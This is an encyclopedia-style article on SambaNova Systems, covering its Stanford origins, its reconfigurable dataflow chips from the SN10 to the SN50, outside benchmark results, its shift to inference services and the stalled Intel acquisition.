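# SambaNova Systems: its dataflow chips, its business and its place in AI compute

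## Founding, first chips and laboratory customers, 2017 to 2022

SambaNova Systems is a Californian company that designs chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and sells their computing power as racks for a customer's own data centre, as a cloud service, and as open models ready to run on either. Rodrigo Liang, Kunle Olukotun and Christopher Ré founded it in November 2017, and Liang is still its chief executive. Tatkar (2024), in *Accelerating Scientific Applications with SambaNova Reconfigurable Architecture*, presented the product as a single platform, from the chips up to trained models. In 2026 SambaNova was preparing to ship the SN50, a chip for AI agents. In its first five years, the company focused more on laboratories and large firms that wanted to train their own models.

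An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), sold mainly by Nvidia. Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running examples through the model and correcting its errors. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests.

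In both jobs, moving numbers often takes more time than calculating with them. Plasticine, a 2017 Stanford design whose structure reappears in SambaNova's chips, was specified to do 12.3 trillion operations a second, with memory delivering 51.2 gigabytes a second. Suppose it has to multiply two very long lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the products. Each pair takes up eight bytes and needs two operations, so the memory delivers 6.4 billion pairs a second, enough for 12.8 billion operations. That is about a thousandth of the chip's capacity.

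### The founders and the Stanford research

Olukotun and Liang had already built a processor together. Olukotun, a Stanford professor of electrical engineering and computer science, led the Hydra project, which put several processors on one chip at a time when designers usually gained speed by making a single processor faster. He then founded Afara Websystems to make such chips for servers, with Liang as director of engineering. Sun Microsystems bought Afara in 2002 and turned its design into the Niagara processor. Electronic Design's *Startup Starts Out with $56 Million for Machine Learning Chips* credits Niagara with combining multicore and multithreading for the first time. Liang stayed at Sun and then Oracle, which acquired Sun in 2010. There, according to SambaNova (2018), he ran one of the industry's largest processor engineering groups and released 12 major processors and other chips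 over 15 years.

Ré, a software researcher at Stanford, worked on database theory and on systems that apply machine learning to large, messy collections of data. He won a MacArthur fellowship in 2015. He and Michael Cafarella had founded Lattice, which used machine learning to answer queries from databases, and sold it to Apple in 2017. SambaNova traced its technology largely to research the two professors did with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

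*Plasticine* (Prabhakar, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), with Olukotun as last author, presented the hardware half of that research. A chip designed for one task is efficient, but few tasks justify the cost of designing it. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, suits many tasks, but they must rewire it bit by bit, and more than 60% of its area and power goes into the programmable wiring. The design that *Plasticine* describes is a compromise between the two. Users can rewire it, but only in units that handle whole 32-bit numbers.

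Prabhakar and colleagues chose those units by looking for patterns that parallel programs have in common, and settled on four. Map applies a function to every element of a collection; FlatMap does the same but may return several results for an element, or none; Fold combines all the results into one; HashReduce sorts results into bins and combines each bin. Multiplying two matrices, for instance, is a Map over the cells of the answer with a Fold inside each cell. The chip does arithmetic in Pattern Compute Units, each of which passes 16 parallel lanes of numbers through six successive stages. Its Pattern Memory Units each hold 256 kilobytes of data and do their own address calculations, so the compute units do not have to. The design has 64 of each unit in a 16-by-8 array.

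The Stanford group designed Plasticine in detail but did not manufacture it for the study. They estimated its area at 113 square millimetres and its maximum power at 49 watts, and simulated it clock cycle by clock cycle on 13 programs. They ran the same programs on a real FPGA of the same manufacturing generation. Plasticine was between 1.4 and 95 times as fast, and up to 76.9 times as fast per watt. The smallest speedup was on the list-multiplying task described above. It almost exactly matched the ratio between the two machines' memory speeds, so extra arithmetic capacity did not help. The largest was on an image-recognition network, where the chip could keep weights and partial results in its own memory and reuse them.

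These figures are simulated and assume a clock of 1 gigahertz for Plasticine, against 150 megahertz for the FPGA. The comparison did not include a GPU, the type of chip SambaNova would have to outperform. Because Plasticine was flexible, it needed between 3.9 and 42.8 times the area of a chip designed to run a single program at the same speed, according to the paper. The ratio was lowest for matrix multiplication and highest for PageRank, a graph algorithm with irregular memory access. This suited SambaNova, which was about to specialise in neural networks, because they rely heavily on matrix multiplication.

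In *Spatial*, Koeplinger, Feldman and colleagues (2018) argued that programming models had limited the adoption of reconfigurable hardware. Low-level languages were laborious, and higher-level tools mixed software and hardware ideas haphazardly. Spatial is a language and compiler that can target both FPGAs and chips like Plasticine from the same source code. On an FPGA rented from Amazon, Spatial programs were on average 42% shorter than those written in a commercial tool and ran 2.9 times as fast. Because these tests used an FPGA, they are evidence for the language more than for Plasticine.

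### Dataflow, and what it costs

SambaNova calls its chips Reconfigurable Dataflow Units (RDUs). *RDARuntime* (Glick, Sabnis and colleagues, 2023), a paper by company engineers, describes the RDU as a checkerboard of compute and memory units joined by switches. The units have the same names as in Plasticine.

For example, one layer of a neural network performs three operations: it multiplies the input by a grid of weights, adds a constant to each result, and replaces negative results with zero. A GPU can run each operation as a separate kernel, a program that the chip executes as one unit before it receives the next. If the results fill 100 megabytes, the first kernel writes 100 megabytes to memory. The second reads them back, adds the constants and writes 100 megabytes again. The third reads those results, replaces the negative ones with zero and writes another 100 megabytes. The results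 move between the chip and memory five times, when one write would be enough, and launching each kernel adds a short delay.

On a dataflow chip, one group of compute units does the multiplication, a neighbouring group does the addition and a third does the zeroing. When the first group finishes a small piece of the data, it passes it on through a nearby memory unit and starts on the next, so all three groups can work on different pieces at the same time. Only the finished result, 100 megabytes, leaves the chip.

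The contrast is fair for a GPU that runs each operation as a separate kernel, but less so for a well-programmed one. Programmers can also combine operations into a single GPU kernel, which is called operator fusion, and they commonly do so for a chain this short. The case for dataflow is stronger for longer, more varied chains, because fusing many unlike operations on a GPU takes either a good compiler or laborious manual work.

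This approach shifts work to the compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip. A GPU assigns work to free units as it runs, but a dataflow compiler has to place every operation on particular units in advance and route the connections between them. It also has to balance the stages of the pipeline, since the slowest one limits the speed of the whole. In the Stanford version, Prabhakar and colleagues had the compiler lay out the program on imaginary units without size limits, cut those into pieces that fit the real ones, and then place and connect the pieces. There is no known fast, exact method for the cutting step, so they used rules of thumb. Compilation finished or failed within minutes, compared with hours for an FPGA. It can fail because a program may not fit on the chip as written.

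### The SN10, the SN30 and the money behind them

The first RDU on sale was the SN10. Vishwanath (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Accelerators For Science*, a talk at Argonne National Laboratory, compared its specifications with those of Nvidia's A100, the leading GPU of the period. The SN10 has 40 billion transistors and 640 compute units, ten times as many units as Plasticine. Its estimated peak of somewhat over 300 trillion operations a second is about the same as the A100's 312 trillion, but the two designs differ in memory. The SN10 has more than 300 megabytes on the chip, against 40 megabytes in the A100's main cache, and Vishwanath also lists 512 gigabytes of DDR4 memory alongside the chip.

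DDR, the standard memory in servers, is cheap and has a large capacity, but it is slow for an accelerator. GPUs such as the A100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is much faster but holds much less. SambaNova left HBM out of the SN10 and its successor, the SN30, and relied on streaming to reduce traffic to DDR. It first added HBM in the SN40L, which *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024) describes as having all three kinds of memory.

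The SN10's memory had high capacity but low bandwidth, which suited training better than chatbots. Training needs a lot of memory because the system must keep every layer's intermediate results until it has worked back through the network to correct the errors. It also processes many examples together, so each reading of the parameters from memory serves all of them. A language model answering one person has to read its parameters again for every word or so it produces, and does little arithmetic with them each time. The SN10 could still do inference, and SambaNova sold it for both jobs.

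In March 2018 SambaNova announced its first large funding round, a $56 million Series A led by the venture firm Walden International and by GV, the venture arm of Google's parent. Walden's chairman, Lip-Bu Tan, became chairman of SambaNova's board and later chief executive of Intel. Electronic Design reported at the time that it was unclear whether the company was aiming at training, inference or both. Intel's venture arm, Intel Capital, led SambaNova's $150 million Series B.

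SambaNova raised a $676 million Series D in April 2021, led by SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 and joined by the Singaporean state investors Temasek and GIC. The company put its valuation at more than $5 billion and its total funding at more than $1 billion. The A, B and D rounds add up to $882 million, which leaves at least $118 million for the Series C and any other funding. By then the company's main offering had shifted from the hardware itself to Dataflow-as-a-Service, a subscription for firms that wanted AI without running the infrastructure.

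### What the national laboratories bought

SambaNova began selling its first system, DataScale, in December 2020. By then its users included the Argonne, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos national laboratories in the US.

Argonne's first installation was only half a rack, holding two nodes with eight RDUs each, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *System Overview*. It stood in a testbed alongside machines from Cerebras, Graphcore, Groq and Intel's Habana. Vishwanath said the testbed's purpose was to learn how usable and how fast such accelerators are, and how to combine them with the laboratory's supercomputers. The purchase was therefore more a trial than an endorsement of SambaNova. The facility later reported that scientists used the system to forecast weather, simulate fluid flow in engines and process high-resolution images.

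Lawrence Livermore (LLNL), in California, simulates nuclear weapons and fusion experiments, and its researchers wanted neural networks to take over some of the slowest calculations in those simulations. The laboratory expected the SambaNova systems to make its models more accurate and help it handle growing volumes of data in its work on the nuclear stockpile, fusion energy and basic science. Los Alamos shares responsibility for the stockpile with Livermore. Less has been published about its early use of the machines than about the work at the other two laboratories, each of which produced a study in 2021.

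A team from Argonne and SambaNova, including Murali Emani and Venkatram Vishwanath, published the first of them, *Accelerating Scientific Applications With SambaNova Reconfigurable Dataflow Architecture*. One of their cases came from neutrino physics, where a neural network learns to separate the tracks of interest from cosmic rays in images recorded by liquid-argon detectors. According to The Next Platform's *AI Systems Startup Scales Argonne's Cosmic Cleanup*, Nvidia's V100 GPU ran out of memory on even a single batch of full-size images, so the researchers had been halving each side to 640 by 1,024 pixels and losing detail. On DataScale they trained the same model, with the same settings, on the full-size images.

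The team also trained networks on images of more than 50,000 by 50,000 pixels. At three colour channels and two bytes per value, one such image takes up 15 gigabytes before the network computes anything, so half a terabyte of slow memory could be useful. SambaNova's vice president of product, Marshall Choy, told The Next Platform that accuracy exceeded 90% and that an RDU could train on up to 32 full-size images at a time, compared with one on an A100.

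The result is persuasive evidence of capacity but weaker evidence of speed. The GPU in the experiment was the V100, a generation older than the A100. The reported gain in accuracy came after an equal number of passes through the training data, so it doesn't show how long each pass took.

In *Is Disaggregation possible for HPC Cognitive Simulation?*, Wyatt, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) asked whether a supercomputer could save time by sending its neural-network work to a separate accelerator over the network, despite the transfer delay. They connected a DataScale system with eight SN10 chips to Livermore's Corona supercomputer by a 100-gigabit link and tested two small models. The Livermore study had no SambaNova authors, though engineers from the vendors helped tune every machine in it.

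Hermit, with 2.8 million parameters, replaces an atomic physics calculation in Hydra, a code that simulates fusion experiments. The simulation divides space into zones, and each zone needs two or three results from Hermit at every time step. Because each material has its own version of the model, the requests arrive in many small batches, and the simulation waits for the results. The other model, with 700,000 parameters, reconstructs the boundaries between materials and had to process 100,000 samples a second.

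On Hermit, the best configuration of one RDU answered the smallest requests in 0.04 milliseconds, while the A100 took 0.12 milliseconds for a single sample. Over the network, the RDU answered a batch of four in 0.05 milliseconds and was faster than a local GPU for batches of 4 to 256. With large batches the A100 was faster, reaching 21.6 million samples a second against the RDU's 8.1 million, or 6.4 million over the network. On the boundary model, the two chips were about level on small batches, but on large ones the RDU passed 140,000 samples a second while the A100 barely exceeded its target. If anything, the comparison disadvantaged the RDU, since its timings included moving data to and from system memory and the GPU's did not.

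Software mattered about as much as the choice of chip. Nvidia's tools, which combine layers and reduce launch delays, made the A100 more than five times as fast as it was with standard code, cutting the time per sample from 0.65 milliseconds to 0.12. The RDU's best figures needed an engineer to place the model on the chip by hand, and at the largest batch size a poor choice of how finely to divide the data made it ten times slower. Wyatt and colleagues also report that the original boundary model did not translate well to the dataflow design. They had to shrink its largest layers and replace one type of layer with another before it ran properly, and they then ran the changed version on the GPU too. Some of the work of fitting the program to the chip, which the previous pages described as the compiler's job, therefore fell to the people who wrote the program.

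They reasonably declined to generalise beyond workloads of this kind, since both models are thousands of times smaller than the language models that SambaNova would soon be selling. insideHPC's *SambaNova Delivers AI for Science System to Argonne* (November 2022) announced a second DataScale system for the testbed, with SN30 chips, and named large language models among the system's intended workloads. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility lists eight nodes of eight RDUs in four full racks, four times as many chips as before.

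## The SN40L chip and the enterprise model platform, 2023 to 2024

SambaNova launched the SN40L in September 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *SambaNova launches AI inference cloud*. It was the company's first chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and SambaNova built its main language-model products around it.

Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. They answer a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. Each parameter it reads from memory is used for every token in the prompt, so speed is usually limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. In the second, decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time, and speed is usually limited by how fast it can read from memory. This limit put the SN10 and SN30 at a disadvantage in decode.

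### Compute units, memory units and fusion

The SN40L keeps the general layout of the earlier chips. The analyst Jon Peddie, in *SambaNova tackles AI's memory wall*, describes two dies in one package, with 1,040 compute units, 1,040 memory units and a peak of 638 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A compute unit can apply one operation to many numbers at once, or work as a systolic array, a grid of cells that multiply and add numbers as they pass through, which suits matrix multiplication. Each memory unit holds half a megabyte, twice as much as in Plasticine, and can transpose a grid of numbers (swap its rows and columns) by reading them in a different order. Three programmable networks connect the units: one for batches of numbers, one for single numbers, and one for the control signals that synchronize the stages.

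SambaNova's engineers demonstrated the benefit of operator fusion on this chip with the Monarch FFT, which computes a Fourier transform mostly by matrix multiplication. The computation begins with a matrix multiplication, an element-by-element multiplication and a transpose, and then multiplies matrices again. By their count, the chip performs 39.5 operations for each byte it moves to or from external memory when every step is a separate kernel. Fusing the first three steps raises this to 102.6, and fusing all of them raises it to 410.4, because the intermediate results never leave the chip.

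An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second and read about 2 terabytes a second, so it needs roughly 150 operations per byte before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. At 39.5 operations per byte it could reach about a quarter of its peak, and at 102.6 about two-thirds. The SN40L has more arithmetic for each byte of bandwidth. Its HBM delivers about 1.8 terabytes a second, so its threshold is near 350 operations per byte, which only the fully fused version reaches. The SN40L therefore depends on fusion more than the A100 does.

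SambaNova reported that, across a wider set of programs, the SN40L ran 2 to 13 times as fast with fusion as without it. These results don't show how the chip compares with a well-programmed GPU. The company also says its compiler can fit a whole decoder layer of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model into one kernel and run it repeatedly.

### Three memories and the decode ceiling

The SN40L has 520 megabytes of fast SRAM spread across the chip, 64 gigabytes of HBM in the same package, and up to 1.5 terabytes of directly attached DDR. SRAM holds the data that the compute units are working on, HBM holds the parameters of the model in use, and DDR holds models waiting for a request.

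SambaNova added HBM so that its chips could read a model from memory faster. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Sixteen SN40L chips read about 28.8 terabytes a second from HBM, enough to read the whole model about 206 times a second. If each reading produces one token, a single user can get at most 206 tokens a second. The real figure would be lower, since the chips must also exchange data and read stored results for the earlier tokens. *DABench-LLM* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts the external memory bandwidth of the SN30 at only 0.2 terabytes a second. At that speed, sixteen chips could not exceed 23 tokens a second.

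SambaNova nevertheless reported 457 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 16 chips. It used speculative decoding, in which a small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens before the first mistake and replaces the wrong one with the correct token. One reading of the 140 gigabytes of weights can therefore yield several tokens, and if the checking is exact, the text is the same as the large model would produce alone. To get from 206 to 457 tokens a second, each pass must yield at least 2.2 tokens on average.

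The gain depends on how predictable the text is and how well the two models match. Argonne's *LLM-Inference-Bench* tested the technique on an A100 and found that a draft model with 68 million parameters sped up Llama-2-7B but not the larger Mixtral-8x7B, and that the benefit shrank as sequences grew longer. The figure of 457 therefore depends on the models and prompts used, unlike the ceiling of 206, which follows from the hardware.

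### A trillion parameters in small pieces

SambaNova justified the large DDR memory mainly by pointing to Composition of Experts (CoE), a system in which a router model sends each prompt to one of many separately trained models. Its demonstration, Samba-CoE, had 150 experts based on Llama 7B, with just over a trillion parameters in total. The system keeps the experts in DDR and the router in HBM. When the router picks an expert that is not in HBM, the system copies it there, removing the least recently used expert if space is short.

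At 16 bits, the 150 experts take up 2.1 terabytes. Eight SN40Ls have 512 gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 36 experts, but their DDR can hold the whole collection several times over. Eight H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100, have 640 gigabytes of HBM and must fetch any further experts from the host computer over a slower link. SambaNova says an SN40L node can copy models from DDR to HBM at more than a terabyte a second, so a 14-gigabyte expert loads in about 14 milliseconds. With an expert already loaded, the eight chips could generate at most 14 or 15 tokens in that time, so the delay is small for an answer of several hundred tokens.

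Samba-CoE's trillion parameters are organized differently from those of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. An MoE model is a single network whose developers train all its parts together. In many of its layers, a gate selects among several sub-networks for every token; Mixtral-8x7B, for instance, has eight in each layer and uses two. All of them normally stay in fast memory because the next token may use any of them. CoE selects an expert only once per prompt, and its experts are complete models that the owner can replace one at a time. An expert can itself be an MoE model. Only one expert generates each answer, so each Samba-CoE answer comes from a 7-billion-parameter model.

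SambaNova's engineers reported that an eight-chip node ran Samba-CoE 3.7 times as fast as Nvidia's DGX H100 and 6.6 times as fast as the DGX A100, both servers with eight GPUs. They estimated the DGX times rather than measuring them. The advantage depends on how often prompts call for an expert outside fast memory. If nearly all prompts went to the same 30 experts, the GPUs would have those loaded too, and SambaNova's extra DDR would make little difference.

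*Composition of Experts* (Jain, Raju and colleagues, 2024), a paper by SambaNova researchers, describes a router that chooses an expert model for each prompt. The team first labelled each training prompt with whichever of five models answered it best, using a language model as the judge. They found no pattern that a router could learn, since similar prompts had different best models, and suggested that the models' training data overlapped. Sorting prompts by subject, such as medicine or coding, gave much clearer groups. The final router therefore picks a category first and then uses the model assigned to it. The team assigned models to categories by solving an optimisation problem with a cap on total parameters. In one version, prompts that the router could not classify with confidence went to a general category.

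The system scored 59.4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while using an average of 31 billion parameters per prompt. Its five experts were general-purpose models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, rather than 150 small specialists. The first router's failure also weakens the case for so many experts. If the best model varies from prompt to prompt without a visible pattern, the router can't reliably take advantage of a larger collection.

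### From Samba-1 to SambaCloud

SambaNova (2024) announced the commercial version of the idea, Samba-1, on 28 February as a trillion-parameter model made up of more than 50 open models. A later data sheet, SambaNova's *Samba-1*, lists 92 experts with 1.3 trillion parameters in total. They included chat models for Hungarian, Thai and Serbian, models for law, finance and medicine, and several that turn questions into database queries. Most were variants of open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run because their developers publish the parameters. More than a dozen were large models with 70 billion parameters each.

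Enterprises bought Samba-1 as part of SambaNova Suite, a package of hardware, software and models that ran in the cloud or on their own premises. They could train the experts further on private data and keep the resulting models. They could decide which employees could use each expert and disconnect the system from outside networks. According to SambaNova, Samba-1 could run on a single SN40L node. The company named Accenture and NetApp among the customers and partners using Samba-1. SambaNova's *Announcements & News* also records that the chipmaker Analog Devices deployed the suite in January 2024 and that Fugaku-LLM was added to Samba-1's collection of models in May.

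Liang said Samba-1 rivalled GPT-4, and the company said inference cost a tenth as much as with large monolithic models. The announcement included no test results for either claim. The cost comparison also doesn't separate savings from the model's design from savings due to the chip. A system that sends each prompt to a model with 7 or 70 billion parameters does far less computation than one that uses a trillion parameters for every token, and much of that saving would be available on GPUs too.

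On 10 September 2024, SambaNova opened SambaNova Cloud, now called SambaCloud, which gave developers online access to Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (SambaNova, 2024). The company advertised 461 tokens a second on the 70-billion model and 132 on the largest, both at 16-bit precision. *High Gear for Llama 3.1 405B*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 411 and 129. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, had praised the service in SambaNova's announcement. SambaNova was the fastest provider of the 405-billion model, for which it charged $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Cerebras, which makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer, was faster and somewhat cheaper on the two smaller models.

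SambaNova initially limited the models to about 8,000 tokens of context, although Llama 3.1 can handle 128,000. The stored results that a chip rereads for each new token grow with the length of the text, so the measured speeds are a poor guide to performance on long documents. The largest model takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, and by the same ceiling calculation, 16 chips could read it only about 36 times a second. A speed of 129 tokens a second therefore implies speculative decoding, more chips, or both.

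SambaNova argued that customers should also compare how much hardware each system needs to reach its speed. In its comparison for the 70-billion-parameter model, SambaNova used 16 chips, while Cerebras needed four wafers to reach 445 tokens a second. Groq, another maker of inference chips, needed an estimated 576 chips to reach 250 tokens a second. Peddie warns that these figures rest on SambaNova's assumptions and are not independent benchmarks. Counting chips also favours SambaNova over Groq because each Groq chip has only 230 megabytes of memory.

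The rise of large open-weight models undercut the original case for Composition of Experts (CoE). The 405-billion-parameter model alone takes up most of the HBM in a 16-chip system, and if most customers want the same few models, there are fewer to switch between. HBM bandwidth and operator fusion then matter more, and both are useful with or without CoE.

SambaNova did find other uses for the DDR. In a 2026 product sheet for the chip, now sold as the SN40, it assigns DDR to prompt caches, which save the results of text a model has already processed, and to a catalogue of models, naming Llama, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Qwen. Sacra's *SambaNova Systems* argues that AI agents benefit from keeping hundreds of models on one node and switching between them "in microseconds". But copying a model from DDR to HBM at about a terabyte a second takes 14 milliseconds for 7 billion parameters and 140 for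 70 billion, so switching in microseconds is plausible only between models already in HBM. Fast switching may still be valuable to agents that use several models, but the collection of small experts appears to have lasted less than a year as a main product.

### What outside tests found

Argonne ran the earliest substantial outside test of the SN40L in 2024. *LLM-Inference-Bench* compared eight SN40Ls with four A100s or four H100s on models of roughly 7 and 70 billion parameters. The SN40L system processed more tokens per second than either GPU system. On Llama-3-8B it was the fastest hardware in the study for batches of up to 32 requests. It took longer than the other machines to produce the first token but produced each later token faster.

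Comparing eight SN40Ls with four H100s is less uneven for decoding than the chip counts suggest, because their total HBM bandwidth is similar, at about 14.4 and 13.4 terabytes a second respectively. The SN40Ls' faster decoding is therefore some evidence that the dataflow design helps. The study cannot settle which system was more efficient, because the SambaNova system supported only a few batch sizes and always used eight chips, and the researchers measured power only on Nvidia's GPUs. The study also predates Nvidia's newer B200 GPU.

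*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, April 2026), a more recent comparison from Harvard and Meta, covers eight kinds of hardware. On Llama-3.1-8B with small batches, the SN40 took 49% as long per token as an H100, while Groq took 30% and Cerebras 23%. The team could reach the SN40 only through SambaNova's online service, which doesn't reveal how many chips handled a request or whether a draft model helped, so the result is good evidence of the speed a customer gets but not of the speed per chip. For the 70-billion-parameter model with very long prompts, the team calculated results from hardware specifications. Cerebras offered the best trade-off between delay and energy at small batch sizes, and SambaNova was among the best, along with the H100 and others, only at large ones.

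Golden and colleagues also calculated that the SN40 has only 0.40 times the H100's peak arithmetic speed per square millimetre of silicon. But they used twice the ordinary 16-bit peak for Nvidia's chips (624 trillion operations a second for the A100, for example, instead of 312) and the ordinary 16-bit peak for SambaNova's. With ordinary 16-bit figures for both, the ratio would be nearer 0.8.

The team measured power on the older SN30, the only SambaNova hardware it could physically access. When idle, the SN30 drew 40% of its rated maximum, compared with 20% for the A100 and H100. During decode it drew 75%, compared with 50% to 60% for the Nvidia chips. Golden and colleagues justify using the SN30 because the two generations have similar rated power and differ mainly in their memory. But decode consists largely of reading memory, so the 75% figure may not apply to a chip with HBM. If the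 SN40 also has high idle power, this would matter most to Samba-1's intended customers, since a company's private system may sit unused at night, while a shared cloud service can process other customers' requests. SambaNova quotes an average of 10 kilowatts for a rack of SN40s, low enough for air cooling, but that average depends on how busy the rack is.

The only favourable efficiency figure for the SN40L from outside SambaNova comes from a paper whose last author, Christopher Ré, co-founded the company, though the paper lists him under Stanford only. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) divided models' accuracy by the average power the hardware drew, and the SN40L scored 1.28 times as high as the B200 on Qwen3-32B. Because both chips ran the same model, the ratio mostly reflects the SN40L's power draw, which was about a fifth lower. The metric leaves out how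 long each answer took. The team also ran one query at a time, which suits a study of personal devices but leaves much of a data-centre GPU idle.

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues tested training, not inference, on the SN30. They ran layers of GPT-2 and Llama 2 and measured how much of the chip the compiler used. A language model is too large to fit on the chip at once, so SambaNova's software divides it into sections and loads them one at a time, keeping parameters and intermediate data in DDR memory between sections. The uninterrupted pipeline that makes dataflow attractive therefore exists only within each section.

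The compiler never assigned more than about 60% of the SN30's units, averaged over the run. As the team widened the layers, speed rose from 35.6 to 50.6 trillion operations a second, at best 18.2% of the chip's peak. The main limit was the slow DDR memory, which the SN40L's HBM was meant to relieve, so these results can't be assumed to hold for the newer chip. They also don't show that the SN30 was worse than its rivals. The Cerebras chip reached only about 20% of its peak, and Hu and colleagues decline to rank the three makes of hardware they tested because a fair comparison is hard to set up.

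Spreading the work over more machines slowed training. Llama-2-7B trained at 1,540 tokens a second on the two chips of a single SN30 machine, 945 on four chips in two machines, and 918 on eight chips. Communication between machines took more time than the extra chips saved. The researchers advise customers to stay within one machine whenever the model fits.

Software was also an obstacle for researchers who wanted to run their own programs. Golden and colleagues count more than 3,000 operations in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for neural networks, but only a few hundred in SambaNova's version. Fused attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones, ran 1.12 times as fast on the SN30 as on an A100, but simple operations such as a sine ran up to seven times slower. These limits might affect a laboratory with an unusual model of its own, but they don't affect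 customers who use a ready-made Llama model through SambaCloud.

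## The turn to inference, the failed sale to Intel and the SN50, 2025 to 2026

SambaNova retreated from AI training in April 2025 and cut its staff. xpu.pub's *SambaNova Retreats from Training, Bets on Inference Services* (2025), drawing on a report in EE Times, said the company cut 15% of its workforce. Reuters' *Intel pursued deals that boosted CEO Lip-Bu Tan's fortune, sources say* (2025) reported 77 job cuts in California. If those 77 jobs were the whole cut, the company had a little over 500 employees beforehand.

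Demand was one reason for the change. Three people told Reuters that customers preferred Nvidia's chips because they suit a wider range of AI work than SambaNova's. Software was another reason, because SambaNova's compiler had given trouble to outside researchers who ran their own models, and users of a hosted service don't have to use it. According to xpu.pub, a hosted service also let customers try the chips without a large purchase from an unfamiliar supplier, and let SambaNova manage with less polished developer tools. The site also questioned how good the chips were, since SambaNova had never disclosed results on MLPerf, the industry's standard speed tests.

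The service offered Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Large open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, suited SambaNova's hardware. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,024 gigabytes of HBM in a rack of 16 SN40Ls but not in the 640 gigabytes of a server with eight H100s. R1 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, so it spends more of its time in decode. In July 2025 SambaNova launched SambaManaged, an inference service that it offered to install in other companies' data centres within 90 days, and named DeepSeek first among the models the service would run (SambaNova, 2025).

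### Intel's talks and Tan's two roles

The new strategy did not immediately solve SambaNova's money problems. According to Reuters, the company had been close to running out of cash and found few investors for a new funding round. Bankers thought it was worth $3 billion at most, down from its $5 billion valuation in 2021.

Lip-Bu Tan, SambaNova's chairman and an early investor through his firm Walden, had an interest on both sides of the proposed sale to Intel. He became SambaNova's executive chairman in 2024 to help the business grow faster, and Intel hired him as chief executive in March 2025. Three people told Reuters that Tan asked Intel that summer to look at a deal with SambaNova. The argument for the deal was that SambaNova would bring technology and engineers for AI chips, but people inside Intel disputed this.

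Bloomberg's *Intel Is Said to Be in Talks to Buy Chip Startup SambaNova* (2025) reported on 30 October that the talks were preliminary. By 10 December, according to Reuters, Intel and SambaNova had signed a nonbinding term sheet, and SambaNova's existing investors had provided interim funding. Two days later, SiliconANGLE's *Intel could acquire inference chip startup SambaNova for $1.6B* (2025) cited another Bloomberg report that the talks were advanced and that the deal, worth about $1.6 billion including debt, could close in January. SambaNova also had term sheets from other investors and might still have refused Intel's offer. On 21 January 2026, Bloomberg's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled and the company wanted to raise $300 million to $500 million instead.

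Reuters could not find out why the sale failed. The Next Platform's *SambaNova Pits Its Engineering Against Nvidia For Agentic AI* offers the plausible guess that the price began to look too low after Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for Groq's technology and staff.

Intel had adopted rules for Tan's conflicts of interest. Two people told Reuters that when he stood to benefit, he could not attend or vote in meetings where Intel's board or Intel Capital's investment committee made decisions. If he stepped aside at Intel Capital, the decision passed to the chief financial officer, David Zinsner, who reports to Tan. The rules they described covered decisions but not proposals, and Tan himself had pitched SambaNova to Intel's board. Some employees felt obliged to explore such deals to win his support.

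An Intel spokesperson disputed that Tan's dealmaking posed any problem and said the board's independent audit committee reviews transactions with related parties. Intel would not say whether Tan had put his holdings in a blind trust or whether the board had set up a special committee, two of the remedies corporate governance experts proposed to Reuters. One of them, Daniel Taylor of the Wharton School, also warned against ruling out good investments because a chief executive is well connected.

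Reuters' *Exclusive-Intel looks to put millions more into SambaNova startup* (2026) reported that Intel went on to invest $35 million in February 2026, which with other financing raised its stake from 6.8% to 8.2%, and that it planned to invest another $15 million to reach 9%. Investors valued SambaNova at about $2 billion in February and at $10 billion in July, before counting the new money, so on paper Intel's February shares had gained about fivefold in under five months. Intel's shareholders have not lost money on the investment so far, but that doesn't settle whether Tan should have had a part in it.

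### The SN50

SambaNova announced the SN50, the new funding and a planned collaboration with Intel on 24 February 2026. SambaNova (2026) lists a 5-nanometre process from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, 432 megabytes of SRAM, 64 gigabytes of HBM2E and up to 2 terabytes of DDR5. The Next Platform had guessed that the process would be 3-nanometre.

SambaNova advertises the SN50 as having five times the peak compute of the SN40L. According to xpu.pub's *New Funding and Chip Whisk SambaNova to its Next Stage*, the SN50 is 2.5 times as fast on 16-bit numbers and adds 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed. A customer who runs a model at 16 bits on both chips therefore gets half the advertised gain. The SN50 can store 4-bit numbers to save memory but calculates with them no faster than with 8-bit ones.

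The memory improved much less. The SN50 has 17% less SRAM than the SN40L, the same amount of HBM, and about the same HBM bandwidth, 1.84 terabytes a second. It uses HBM2E, an older type than the SN40L's HBM3. Liang told The Next Platform that the chip doesn't need the newest memory because it can calculate and communicate at the same time, and that HBM2E avoids the crowded supply chain for newer types. ServeTheHome's *SambaNova's SN50 RDU for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) points out that manufacturers are already winding down HBM2E production.

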